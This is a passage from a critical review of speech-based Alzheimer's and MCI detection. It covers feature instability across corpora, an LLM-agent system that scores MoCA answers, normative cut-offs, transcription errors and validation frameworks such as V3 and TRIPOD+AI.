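If the corpora do overlap, about half of the TAUKADIAL speakers were also in the training data when TAUKADIAL was the test set. The text model's results for NCMMSC and Pitt, which don't have this problem, average 0.63. The Pitt result is also weaker evidence of transfer from Mandarin to English than it appears from the corpus labels, because the 82 English speakers in TAUKADIAL described the Cookie Theft picture, as the Pitt speakers did.

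NCMMSC is unusual in other ways. *Exploiting Pre-Trained ASR Models for Alzheimer's Disease Recognition Through Spontaneous Speech* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes clips of 30 to 60 seconds that mix picture descriptions, fluency tests and free conversation, in various accents and dialects. One speaker supplied 47 of the 79 recordings from people with Alzheimer's disease. Lu and colleagues averaged each person's scores before computing the AUC, which limits that speaker's influence on the result. But if they calculated effect sizes from individual recordings, that speaker's habits could have helped to reverse the direction of a feature's effect.

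The recordings contain information about the diagnosis, so a lack of it can't explain Lu and colleagues' near-chance result. Qin and colleagues trained a model on NCMMSC itself and reached 83.2% accuracy at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease, MCI and normal cognition in unseen speakers, though some of that accuracy may come from shortcuts.

### Adding named features to the text model

To improve the worst result, Lu and colleagues combined the text model with a few named features:

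1. Rank 24 core features by their average AUC in the training corpora.
2. Train a small classifier on the best four, called anchors.
3. Average its score with the text model's score, using a fixed weight.

With equal weights, the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.785. With three quarters of the weight on the anchors, the AUC on NCMMSC rose from 0.520 to 0.615, but the 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so the anchors may not have helped. GroupDRO, an established method that prioritizes the training corpora where a model does worst, reached 0.504 on NCMMSC. A clinic couldn't know in advance whether its patients resembled the NCMMSC speakers and needed the heavier weighting.

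Any gain comes at least partly from unstable features. The anchors for NCMMSC were pronoun ratio, the share of speech made up of the five most common words, average pause length and speech rate. Lu and colleagues had identified the last two as highly sensitive to how a corpus was recorded. Their procedure selects the features that predict best in the training corpora, even if their direction varies.

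The control experiments rule out some other errors. When the team shuffled the training labels, the average AUC was 0.490, about chance, as expected. Shuffling can't detect repeated recordings, however, because it scrambles the labels of the copies too. A model that used only details such as age and gender had an average AUC of 0.469. The length of the recording or transcript alone gave 0.580, not far below the 0.629 for the anchors alone, though the confidence interval for length ran from 0.458 to 0.694.

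A further control used the named features to identify which corpus a recording came from, with an AUC of 0.899. These features were much better at identifying the corpus than at detecting impairment.

### From English to Spanish

*Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that pauses are unstable. The researchers trained a classifier on four fifths of a sample of 117 English speakers from the Pitt Corpus, then tested it on the rest and on 94 Spanish speakers in Chile, half of them patients. Everyone described the Cookie Theft picture, and the groups were similar in age, sex and education.

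| Features | English, AUC | Spanish, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Word type and meaning | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The timing features included the lengths of pauses and words. The other features included the shares of nouns and verbs, how specific the words were, and how much the meaning changed from one word to the next. Pérez-Toro and colleagues suggest that patients struggle to retrieve words in any language, whereas vocabularies differ between languages. *A cross‐linguistic test of automated speech and language analysis* (Perez‐Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in an earlier analysis with 39 Spanish speakers. However, it drew on the same corpus and a Chilean cohort, so it may not be independent.

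The result depends on the choice of classifier. The main classifier was a neural network with connections based on decision trees. With a support vector machine, a standard alternative, the order reversed, and word features did better in Spanish (AUC 0.603) than timing features (0.458 or less). The team also chose among 24 combinations of tree number and depth using AUCs that included the Spanish results, so the 0.75 is probably too high.

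"Timing" may also be a misleading name for what transferred. The best Spanish result came from features of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). These features could include the number of stop words as well as their duration. If the classifier relied on the number, it used something close to the function-word ratio, which was stable in Lu and colleagues' corpora. The word features that transferred badly did not include pronouns or function words, so the two studies' findings may conflict less than the feature names make it seem.

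Word features may have transferred poorly partly because of how the team measured them. It used a separate word model for each language to measure jumps in meaning, and the two models' scores may not be on the same scale. A classifier trained on the English scores could then misclassify Spanish speakers even if the disease had the same effect on both groups.

### Segmentation, tasks and languages

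Segmentation, the division of a recording into speech and silence and into speakers, can alone reverse the direction of a feature. Pérez-Toro and colleagues removed the examiner's speech by hand. *MultiConAD* (2025) notes that the Pitt transcripts include the interviewer's turns, while the TAUKADIAL transcripts include only the participant's.

Suppose that in one minute a healthy person speaks for 48 seconds and is silent for 12, which is 20% silence. A patient speaks for 38 seconds, is silent for 10 and listens to the interviewer for 12. The patient's result depends on what the software does with the interviewer:

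| Interviewer's speech | Patient's silence | Compared with the healthy person |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as speech | 17% | Lower |
| Cut out | 21% | Slightly higher |
| Counted as silence | 37% | Much higher |

The task can also reverse the direction in which a feature differs between impaired and unimpaired people. In *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall*, 25 people with normal cognition spoke for longer than 25 people with MCI when retelling a story, presumably because they remembered more of it. The same researchers had earlier found that impaired people spoke for longer when describing the Cookie Theft picture. Pauses were longer in the impaired group in both tasks. Speech rate is less consistent than pause length. *Cognitive and Structural Correlates of Conversational Speech Timing in Mild Cognitive Impairment* found that the difference in speech rate between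 patients and controls depended on which of three conversational tasks they were doing.

Ikeuchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in five datasets covering English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese. Average pause length was among the 20 most useful features in four of them. Speech rate was useful mainly for reading aloud and picture description, where everyone is given the same material. It was less useful in conversations and personal memories, perhaps because the topic also affects how fast people talk. But they trained a separate classifier on each dataset, so a feature could count as useful in two datasets even if it was linked to the diagnosis in opposite directions.

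Lu and colleagues' data can't show how much the task matters. They report that 29 of the 70 features reversed between picture description and "connected speech", but they class TAUKADIAL as connected speech, although Luz and colleagues used only picture descriptions for it. Apart from NCMMSC, all their corpora consist of picture descriptions, and in each of them silence is higher in the impaired group. Their silence results therefore fit the English and Spanish study when the task is the same.

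In Lu and colleagues' analysis, Pitt patients spoke faster than controls, which contradicts both theory and the meta-analysis and remains unexplained. The mixed tasks in NCMMSC can't explain it, because Pitt is a different dataset. If the software counted the interviewer's words as the patient's, patients who needed more prompting could appear to speak faster, but this explanation is untested. Disease stage may also matter, since Chou contains people with MCI and Pitt mostly people with dementia.

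Pronoun use depends more clearly on the language spoken. Bose and colleagues asked six Bengali speakers with Alzheimer's disease and eight controls to tell a story from a picture book. The patients used fewer pronouns than the controls, whereas English-speaking patients usually use more. An English speaker who can't find the word for a character can say "he", but a Bengali speaker can often leave out the subject.

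This can't be the whole explanation, because Mandarin also lets speakers drop pronouns, yet impaired people used more pronouns in Lu and colleagues' Mandarin recordings. The type of pronoun may matter. *Changes in Pronoun Use a Decade before Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Bittner, Frankenberg and Schröder, 2022) compared six German speakers, recorded about ten years before diagnosis, with six controls. The groups differed in their use of only three of nine pronoun types, including the impersonal *man* ("one"). A single pronoun ratio would combine all nine, so the same rise could have different causes in two languages.

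### What does a reversal mean?

A feature's effect may appear to reverse between corpora only because of sampling error. To rule this out, researchers need a confidence interval for the effect in each corpus as well as its direction. A real reversal can have several explanations.

If software counts the interviewer's speech as the patient's silence, it isn't measuring the patient's pauses correctly. Researchers can check for this error by marking the pauses by hand in some of the recordings. If the reversal disappears with the hand-marked pauses, it came from the software rather than the disease, and better segmentation should fix it.

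Speaking time can indicate different things in different tasks, even if the software measures it perfectly. A long story retelling can reflect good memory, while a long picture description can reflect difficulty getting to the point. When that happens, a classifier can't reuse the weight it learned for speaking time in one task on the other. Giving the same people both tasks would show whether the difference in meaning comes from the tasks or from differences between the groups studied.

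The Bengali result, which so far comes from six patients, may mean that the same impairment affects speech differently in another language. That would be compatible with construct validity, but the same explanation could be used to excuse any result that doesn't fit. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers predicted the direction of the effect from a language's grammar before collecting the recordings, and then found that pronoun use varied with word-finding ability in each language.

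Named features make these checks easier. A researcher can listen to a pause and often hear whether the patient was searching for a word or the interviewer was speaking. There is no comparable way to check one of the 768 numbers that XLM-R produces from a transcript.

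## Does scoring clinical test answers restore construct validity without losing accuracy?

Unlike the length of a pause, an answer in a memory test can be marked right or wrong. Software that marks these answers can use the scoring rules of an established test and rely on much of the evidence that the test measures impairment. In *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, Kang and colleagues describe a system of this kind that was slightly more accurate than ordinary classifiers on 68 people. This fits their view that better measurement need not reduce accuracy. But the difference was only two to four people, and clinicians probably used the same tests to make the diagnoses.

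### From an answer to a decision

The system uses Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, in several roles that the paper calls agents. It scores eight tasks. Six are from the MoCA, worth 13 of its 30 points: naming pictured animals, repeating digits, subtracting 7s from 100, repeating sentences, listing animals for a minute, and explaining what two things have in common. The other two are from the Hong Kong List Learning Test, in which participants hear the same 16 words three times and try to recall them after 10 and 30 minutes.

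One participant's list of animals, in Cantonese, was full of hesitations and repetitions. The system handled it as follows:

1. An examiner agent, whose prompt contains the rules for this task, picked out 12 different animals. They included a camel, although the participant had said only the first syllable.
2. The examiner passed a list to a fixed function, an ordinary piece of code that counts the entries. Kang and colleagues use code because language models often count badly.
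3. A verifier agent, which is the same model with a different prompt, compared the animals with the transcript and passed them. It can send an answer back up to three times, after which the system accepts the answer anyway.
4. The MoCA gives one point for 11 or more animals, so the participant got the point.

The list passed to the function also included "bear", which the participant never mentioned, so the count was 13 instead of 12. The verifier did not catch the error. The function counts reliably, but it includes any items the language model wrongly adds to the list.

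The system compares each person's scores with norms for their age and education. It flags anyone who scores below the 16th percentile on the MoCA tasks or more than one standard deviation below average on either word-list recall. In another of the paper's examples, a 75-year-old man with six years of schooling scores 10 out of 13 on the MoCA tasks, above his group's 16th percentile of 7.8. His recall scores are 0.71 and 0.83 standard deviations below average, so the system classifies him as healthy.

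This version needs no training on patients. In a second version, a support vector machine learns from 334 participants how to combine the scores.

Another agent writes a report on the person's memory, language, attention and executive function. One sample report rates all four as normal but gives the person a "moderate" risk level and mentions possible mild cognitive changes. The system bases its decision on the scores, not on this report. Cui and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's language model, each speaker's recording and diagnosis, then trained their system on the explanations it wrote. Those explanations were written to fit a known diagnosis, so they aren't evidence for it.

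### Agreement with human scorers

Kang and colleagues used recordings of 1,063 older Cantonese speakers, 402 of whom had human-made transcripts. They tested the system on 68 of the 402. The table shows how often its score exactly matched the human score, and what happened when they removed the verifier or the fixed functions.

| Task and maximum score | Full system | Without verifier | Without functions |
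|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming (3) | 97.0% | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| Repeating digits (2) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 77.3% |
| Subtracting 7s (3) | 82.4% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| Repeating sentences (2) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| Listing animals (1) | 98.5% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Finding similarities (2) | 82.3% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| **Weighted average of the six** | 90.5% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Word recall after 10 minutes (16) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 27.9% |
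| Word recall after 30 minutes (16) | 92.6% | 92.6% | 23.5% |

The word-list results are the most impressive, because there are 17 possible scores and the system was never wrong by more than one word. Agreeing with human scorers is much easier on the animal task, which is worth only one point, so an error in the count may not change the score. The count was off by 0.54 animals on average. If 90% of people earn the point, a program that gives it to everyone will agree with human scorers 90% of the time. A chance-corrected measure of agreement would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

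The verifier helps mainly with subtraction and similarities, but it can only check what the examiner has extracted. One participant started correctly with 93, made several mistakes, and ended by subtracting 7 from 64 to get 57. The MoCA gives credit for a correct subtraction even after an earlier error, so the 57 should count. The examiner twice invented numbers, which the verifier rejected. The examiner then kept only 93 and 84, omitting the valid 57, so the participant would lose a point.

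Other disagreements are matters of judgement. Asked what a train and a bicycle have in common, one participant said both use wheels to move. The examiner accepted this, as the human assessor had, but the verifier overruled the examiner, judging the answer too concrete. Human scorers aren't a perfect standard either. Kang and colleagues report that assessors and transcribers often disagree about whether somebody pronounced a repeated sentence correctly.

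### A lead of four people

For comparison, the team trained several classifiers directly on transcripts of the same answers. The best used BERT, a pretrained text model. The test set had 68 participants, 25 labeled "at risk" of Alzheimer's disease and 43 healthy controls. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| System | At-risk people flagged (of 25) | Healthy people flagged (of 43) | Accuracy |
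|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed language features | 21 | 16 | 70.6% |
| Language model reasoning from transcripts | 20 | 15 | 70.6% |
| BERT | 18 | 7 | 79.4% |
| Answer scoring with fixed cut-offs | 18 | 5 | 82.4% |
| Answer scoring, trained | 18 | 3 | 85.3% |
| Trained, without verifier | 12 | 2 | 77.9% |
| Trained, without functions | 19 | 6 | 82.4% |

BERT and both versions of the full system found the same number of at-risk people. Scoring the answers helped only by reducing false positives, from 7 with BERT to 3 or 5 with the full system, depending on the version.

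These differences could easily be due to chance. The trained version was right about four more people than BERT. In the case most favourable to it, the two systems disagreed only about those four. If neither system were better, all four disagreements would go the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. For the version with fixed cut-offs, which leads BERT by two people, the lowest possible probability is 0.5. The results also can't rule out that answer scoring is slightly less accurate than BERT.

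The paper reports the highest F1, 80.2%, for the version with fixed cut-offs, but this comparison mixes two measures. The F1 scores for BERT and the trained version describe the at-risk group alone, while the precision and recall given for the fixed cut-offs only make sense as averages over both groups. For the at-risk group alone, the version with fixed cut-offs has an F1 of 75%, between BERT's 72% and the trained version's 78.3%.

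The results without the fixed functions are evidence against inferring good measurement from good accuracy. Without these functions, the word-recall scores matched the human ones for only about a quarter of people and were off by more than two words on average. Yet the trained classifier was right about 56 people, compared with 58 for the full system. It could probably adjust to the errors because its training scores had the same ones. Fixed cut-offs can't adjust, and removing the functions reduced their accuracy from 82.4% to 69.1%.

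In this experiment, BERT also had little opportunity to gain accuracy from a shortcut. Every system worked from human-made transcripts, so none could use shortcuts in the audio, although a text classifier can still pick up irrelevant habits of speech. The study therefore shows that interpretable scoring can compete with a text classifier on the same transcripts. To test whether validity and accuracy conflict, researchers would need recordings with a known shortcut, and recordings from a second site where that shortcut no longer works.

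### Were the labels independent of the tests?

Kang and colleagues do not state, in their paper or its appendices, the rule the assessors used to label participants. Meng, Mak and colleagues, in *Integrated and Enhanced Pipeline System to Support Spoken Language Analytics*, describe what appears to be the same corpus, with the same funding, entry requirements and 90-minute sessions. They report that clinicians classified people from recordings of their cognitive tests, which include the MoCA and the word list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Neurocognitive Disorders through Analyses of Topic Evolution and Cross-Modal Consistency*, mention a specialist's rating from 0 to 4 for the same project, with 0 and 1 counted as healthy.

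The diagnoses are therefore probably affected by criterion contamination. But clinicians can't have made them just by applying the system's cut-offs to their own scores. The system reproduces those scores so closely that it would then have matched nearly all the diagnoses, and it got 12 of 68 wrong.

The system also produced fewer false positives than expected. If the norms are right, about 16% of healthy people fall below each cut-off. The system flags anyone who fails at least one of three checks, so it should flag between 16% of healthy people (if the three results always agree) and 41% (1 − 0.84³, if they are unrelated). It flagged only 5 of 43, or 12%. The controls may have been unusually fit volunteers, the norms may be too lenient, or people may have been counted as healthy partly because they had done well on these tests. Whatever the reason, a screening programme that uses the same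 cut-offs on ordinary older people should expect more false positives than the study found.

Contamination also weakens Kang and colleagues' argument that the system measures real cognitive abilities. They cite the word-recall counts, which had the most influence on the trained classifier, because poor recall is an early symptom of Alzheimer's disease. But these counts would also have the most influence if the clinicians had looked at recall when they assigned the labels.

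Most of the accuracy seems to come from the choice of tasks rather than the scoring method. *On the Within-class Variation Issue in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same project's recordings of 385 people telling a story from pictures. Its text classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 63–64%. BERT's results on the test answers correspond to about 78%, without any agents or scoring rules. Test answers may contain more information about memory than stories do, or they may be closer to what the clinicians used for the label. The classification method may also explain part of the gap, because Li and colleagues' more elaborate method reached an AUC of 0.81 on the stories.

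A study could separate these explanations by using a label from outside the session, such as an amyloid scan, a later diagnosis, or an examination by a doctor who hasn't seen the test results. Applying the cut-offs to the human scores would also help. If the human scores gave 82% accuracy too, the remaining errors would come from the tests or the labels, not the software.

### Schooling and the cut-off

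MoCA scores depend heavily on education. Kang and colleagues took their norms from a Hong Kong study whose groups total 794 people. The table shows their cut-offs converted back to the full 30-point scale, each being the 16th percentile for people of that age and schooling.

| Years of schooling | Aged 65–69 | Aged 70–79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 17 | 15 |
| 4–6 | 19 | 18 |
| 7–9 | 21 | 20 |
| 10–12 | 22 | 22 |
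| More than 12 | 25 | 22 |

A clinic that flagged everyone who scored below 22 would flag more than half of the people with up to three years of schooling, whose typical scores are 21 in the younger group and 19 in the older one. Adjusted norms prevent this, so a system that uses them has an advantage over a classifier that learns one rule for everybody.

The adjustment is crude, however. On the system's 13-point scale, a 75-year-old who scores 9 passes with nine years of schooling but fails with ten. Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of learning. Some groups are small, and the cut-off for people aged 80 or over with more than six years of schooling comes from only 21 people, so the three or four lowest scorers largely determine it. The table has no cut-offs for people aged 60 to 64, although the study accepted them.

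Kang and colleagues also had no norms for their six tasks alone, so they multiplied the published norms by 13/30. This assumes that healthy people lose points at the same rate on the tasks the team kept and those it left out. The assumption made little difference, since two other methods of estimating the norms gave almost the same accuracy.

The trained version may partly undo the adjustment. Its inputs include raw scores, adjusted scores and years of education, and more years of education lowered a person's predicted risk. The paper calls this consistent with education-adjusted cut-offs, but those work in the opposite direction, treating the more educated of two people with the same raw score as the greater concern. Education may protect against dementia, as Kang and colleagues suggest, and the effect of one input is hard to interpret when several others overlap with it. Even so, a person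 with little schooling could get a higher risk score for that reason alone.

Norms can distort the label too. *CAtCh* (2025), a study of primary care patients in Chicago, counted people as impaired if their MoCA score was more than one standard deviation below the average for their age and education. Of the 157 people who completed the speech task, 28 met this criterion, but about 25 would meet it in a group that size with no impairment at all. Many of the "impaired" speakers may therefore have been at the lower end of the normal range. If so, even a perfect speech test would look inaccurate when scored against this label.

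None of these norms adjusts for language. The Hong Kong participants all had to be proficient in Cantonese, so the study can't show how the system would score people tested in a second language. They may do worse at repeating sentences, listing animals and remembering words even if their memory is good. Kang and colleagues suggest that others could adapt the system to a new language by rewriting the prompts and replacing the norms. Rewriting prompts is quick, but new norms require testing hundreds of people. Answers to some questions also depend on culture and schooling. In the similarities task, an abstract category such as "transport" scores higher than a practical observation about wheels, and people who had little schooling may be less used to answering in categories.

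### Tasks that the software leaves out

The 17 MoCA points that the system omits cover drawing, connecting numbers and characters in order, tapping at a target digit, recalling five words, and knowing the date and place. The word-list test makes up for the missing recall task. Nothing replaces the drawing tasks, so the system could miss someone whose main difficulty is with spatial tasks.

In defence of the shorter version, Kang and colleagues report that it correlates 0.83 with the full MoCA. But the full score includes the shorter one, which guarantees a high correlation. If the included and omitted tasks vary equally and correlate ρ with each other, the included tasks correlate √((1 + ρ)/2) with the total. This would be 0.71 even if the two sets of tasks were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.83 implies that ρ is only about 0.38. If the spread of each part is instead proportional to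 its points, ρ is about 0.51. The spoken tasks are therefore a moderate guide to the omitted ones and can't replace them.

Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, had the same problem with the Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT), a German screening test. Two of its nine subtests involve sorting and returning tokens by hand. Using recordings of 158 people, they trained a neural network to estimate the total score from the spoken subtests alone. Its estimates correlated up to 0.95 with the experts' totals, but the typical error was about 1.7 points, and MCI covers only scores from 5 to 8. Because the network estimates the missing subtests only from the others, it would probably miss a problem that affects only those two. Its accuracy at identifying MCI and dementia isn't independent evidence, because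 the SKT total defines those categories.

### When software also writes the transcript

Kang and colleagues' results depend on human transcripts, which take far more work than marking the answers. A practical service would need speech recognition, but a word the software misses looks the same as a word the participant forgot, so noise and accent could again affect the score.

Transcription errors matter more for some tasks than others. In Meng and colleagues' study, switching from human to automatic transcripts lowered the best accuracy on 46 people from 80.4% to 69.6%, a difference of five people. Their speech recogniser had been adapted to the corpus and got about 16% of characters wrong. Li and colleagues used a recogniser without such training, and its error rate was 34%. But these classifiers used whole transcripts, and scoring may suffer less because it depends on only a few expected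 words. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) reports that scores from automatic and human transcripts of German speakers had a correlation of 0.92 for naming pictures and 0.99 for listing animals.

Simple scoring worked better on some SKT tasks than on others. Braun and colleagues applied fixed rules to transcripts from the Whisper recogniser, and the scores correlated 0.92 or more with the experts' scores for naming objects, recalling them and reading numbers. This is a good result, given that the speakers wore surgical masks and some had strong dialects. The correlation was only 0.78 for counting symbols, where some people counted silently and Whisper filled the long pauses with words that nobody had said.

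To correct such errors, the researchers trained a network on the rule-based score together with Whisper's internal numbers for the recording. The correlation for counting rose to 0.94, but the corrected score no longer depends on the answer alone. Whisper's numbers reflect the sound as well as the words, so the network could use a speaker's voice or the noise in the room. Without any rule-based score, the same kind of numbers predicted delayed recall with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.81. They may simply reflect how much the person said, but this is harder to check than a list of recalled words. This kind of correction improves agreement with experts but may bring back the problem that answer scoring was meant to solve.

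### Can software mark a picture description?

The Cookie Theft task has no answer key, so researchers have tried to create one. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate seven abilities from 0 (normal) to 3 (severely impaired), including choosing the important details, using specific words, and making clear who "he" or "she" is. A small classifier trained on the ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, classified 41 of the 48 ADReSS test participants correctly (85%). Jin and Matsui's less interpretable system classified 46 of the same people correctly. The more interpretable method therefore seems less accurate on this benchmark, although a difference of five people is too small to be sure.

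The ratings also have faults that an answer key would help prevent. Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed a sample and generally agreed with Claude's explanations, though they knew each speaker's diagnosis. They objected that the model treated informal forms like "hafta" and "outta" as signs of impairment. It also marked speakers down for not describing what the characters think or feel, which the task doesn't require. Healthy people averaged 1.48 out of 3 for impairment on that ability. When the same person had a second visit with an unchanged diagnosis, the two ratings agreed only moderately (0.41 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect).

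Xu and colleagues had a second set of recordings, from Wisconsin, in which the patients had milder impairment. Privacy rules kept them from sending these to Claude, so they trained a simpler model to imitate Claude's ratings. In these recordings, the differences between patients and controls were much smaller, and the ratings' correlations with scores on a word-list memory test were only 0.14 to 0.24 in magnitude. The imitation may partly explain these results, but weak correlations would also be expected from a task that makes little demand on memory.

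*WATCH-SS*, by Pugh, Hill and colleagues, marks signs of difficulty instead of content: filler sounds, repetitions, wrong words, vague speech and delays. Its AUC on ADReSS was 0.80, compared with 0.94 for Wang and colleagues' pretrained models. Some of these signs are too rare to measure well in a short description. Transcribers marked vague speech in only 12 of the 991 training utterances.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Based Approach with Chain-of-Thought for Alzheimer's Detection Using Speech*, came closer to scoring answers against a key. They counted how many of 12 words, such as "stool", "sink" and "cookie", each person used, and included the count in the prompt for a small language model. After training, the model classified 40 of the 48 ADReSS participants correctly from automatic transcripts, compared with 36 without the list and reasoning instructions. Without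 training, it classified only 23 correctly. Training adjusted the model to predict the diagnosis, so it may have relied on other features of the text as well as the 12 words.

The two ways of marking content also differ in what counts as a good answer. Park and colleagues' list contains "child" but not "boy", while under Xu and colleagues' instructions "boy" is the better word because it is more specific. Most MoCA items avoid this problem because the test's designers decided in advance which answers earn a point.

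## How is the validity of a speech test checked before clinical use?

Researchers need to check a speech score before a clinic relies on it, whatever method produced it. V3, a widely used framework for checking digital health tools, consists of verification, analytical validation and clinical validation. Published checklists also cover what researchers should report and what reviewers should look for. A test can satisfy all of these without anyone showing that its score measures impairment, so most of the evidence for this has to come from studies designed to rule out other explanations for the score.

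### V3 and the missing reference standard

*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its framework with walking speed. In verification, engineers check at the bench that a motion sensor records movement accurately. In analytical validation, people wear the sensor, and researchers compare the software's speed estimate with the speed from a trusted timing system. Clinical validation examines whether the measure is informative for a stated purpose in a stated population, for example whether walking speed predicts dementia in older adults. V3 does not cover whether using the tool improves health.

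Construct validity is checked during analytical validation. *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics* describes this step as checking whether the analysis measures the construct it is supposed to measure. In its example, several speech-language pathologists rated how precisely people articulated, from 0 (normal) to 4 (severely impaired), and the software's scores correlated 0.9 with their averaged ratings. Ng and colleagues would call the result a "measure" rather than a "feature", which developers keep because it raises a model's accuracy.

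Measures of memory are harder to check, because a trained listener can't hear memory in a recording the way they can hear slurred consonants. Goldsack and colleagues accept that some new measures have no clear reference standard. They write that evidence of clinical validity then matters more, and that this evidence is mainly a reproducible association with a clinical outcome. For a speech test, the outcome is usually the diagnosis, so V3 ends up relying on evidence that a shortcut can produce. A classifier that relies on room noise could pass. Its microphones would pass verification because they record the noise accurately, and its scores would match the diagnoses as long as the new recordings had the same flaw as the training data.

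Verification can also miss errors. *An automatic measure for speech intelligibility in dysarthrias* applies V3 to a score that depends on commercial speech recognition. The researchers verified the recognition step by checking how well Google's recogniser agreed with Amazon's. Good agreement rules out faults peculiar to one company's software, but both recognisers can make the same mistakes on an unfamiliar accent.

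V3 usefully requires developers to repeat analytical validation when the algorithm changes, and they may need new validation studies for a new population. A speech test that uses another company's recogniser would therefore need another check whenever that company updates its software. Goldsack and colleagues also warn that using the same data for analytical and clinical validation will make a tool look more useful than it is.

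Research on dementia tools has concentrated on clinical validation. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* found clinical validation in 69% of the evidence it reviewed, analytical validation in 34%, and verification in only three papers.

Goldsack and colleagues set no general threshold for acceptable accuracy, because the accuracy needed depends on how the test will be used. Ferrer and colleagues recommend weighting each kind of error by how bad it is, then comparing the weighted total with that of a system that ignores its input. Suppose a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is given to 1,000 people, of whom 50 are impaired. It misses 10 patients and wrongly flags 190 healthy people. If missing a patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total is 290, compared with 500 for flagging nobody and 950 for flagging everybody, so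 the test is worth using. If the two errors are equally bad, the total is 200 for the test and 50 for flagging nobody, so flagging nobody is better, even though the test's AUC is the same in both cases.

### Checklists for authors and reviewers

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. Several would expose problems common in speech research. Researchers have to describe how they processed the data, which would show which version of the Pitt recordings they used. They also have to report how and when they measured each predictor, and whether the people who made the diagnoses were blinded to other results that could have influenced them. They should give confidence intervals for performance and separate figures for important subgroups. They need to report differences between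 centres only if they looked for any.

None of the checklist's 27 items requires evidence that a score measures what its name suggests. A paper about a classifier that uses the silence in the Pitt Corpus could comply with all of them. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

Two companion documents date from 2025, according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*. One of them, STARD-AI, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its additions cover where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, testing on outside data, and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

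Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge how far a study's design could have biased its results. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* explains that the tool has 34 questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating it, plus six items on whether the study applies to the reviewer's question. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool on voice and speech models, describes four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The first domain includes how researchers collected the data, so a reviewer who knew that a team had recorded its patients in a different room could object there. But none of the four domains, as the review describes them, covers what the score means. That omission is reasonable for a formula that only has to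 predict heart attacks, but less so for a test presented as a measure of memory.

Regulation depends heavily on what a company claims. Goldsack and colleagues explained in 2020 that American regulators assess the maker's claims for a product, not everything the product can do. Software that collects data in a drug trial isn't necessarily a medical device, but the same software becomes one if a company sells it to diagnose a condition. In the European Union, organisations called Notified Bodies assess devices before they can carry the CE mark. A company may therefore face lighter requirements if it presents a speech test as a way to recruit people for trials, but meeting those requirements is little evidence that the test would be safe to use for diagnosis.

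### Agreement with other measures

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree strongly with measures of other things. A bathroom scale that tracked people's height as closely as their weight would have good convergent validity, since tall people tend to be heavier, but poor discriminant validity.

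Yeung, Iaboni and colleagues (2021), in *Correlating natural language processing and automated speech analysis with clinician assessment*, compared software measurements of speech with ratings by five clinicians. The clinicians heard 30 Pitt recordings, ten each from healthy people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease, without knowing the diagnoses. They agreed closely in their ratings of word-finding difficulty. Speakers rated as having more difficulty tended to speak more slowly (a correlation of −0.68) and have more silent pauses (0.63).

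These correlations are too strong to dismiss as chance, but part of the agreement follows from the clinicians' definition of word-finding difficulty, which included pauses and hesitation. The longer list of results is less convincing. The team tested 540 features, so about 27 would correlate with any rating at the 5% level by chance. They found 31 for word-finding difficulty and 20 for incoherence. The 31 include several measures of how often the sound wave crosses zero, which have no obvious connection with finding words. Background noise affects that rate, and in the original Pitt recordings the noise differs between patients and controls, so noise could explain the correlation.

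*Benchmarking speech biomarkers of Alzheimer's against cognitive and neural measures* (2026) compares how well several kinds of test separate patients from controls. In the study, 33 patients and 33 healthy people completed verbal fluency tasks and memory tests and had brain scans. A classifier based on the fluency recordings had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.90 for tests of memory for events. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.94, so the speech classifier could be clearly worse. Similar AUCs also don't establish convergent validity, because two tests can separate the same groups equally well for unrelated reasons. Correlating the two tests' scores among the patients alone and among the controls alone would check for it.

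### The 2026 phone test

The largest of these studies, *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (König, Tröger and colleagues, 2026), tested 736 people from five European research cohorts. It used the ki:elements software that researchers had earlier tried on 75-year-old Swedes. Four of the paper's authors work for ki:elements. An automated caller gives the word-list and naming tasks, and the software combines 70 features of the answers, such as the gaps between words and the improvement over repeated attempts, into a single score.

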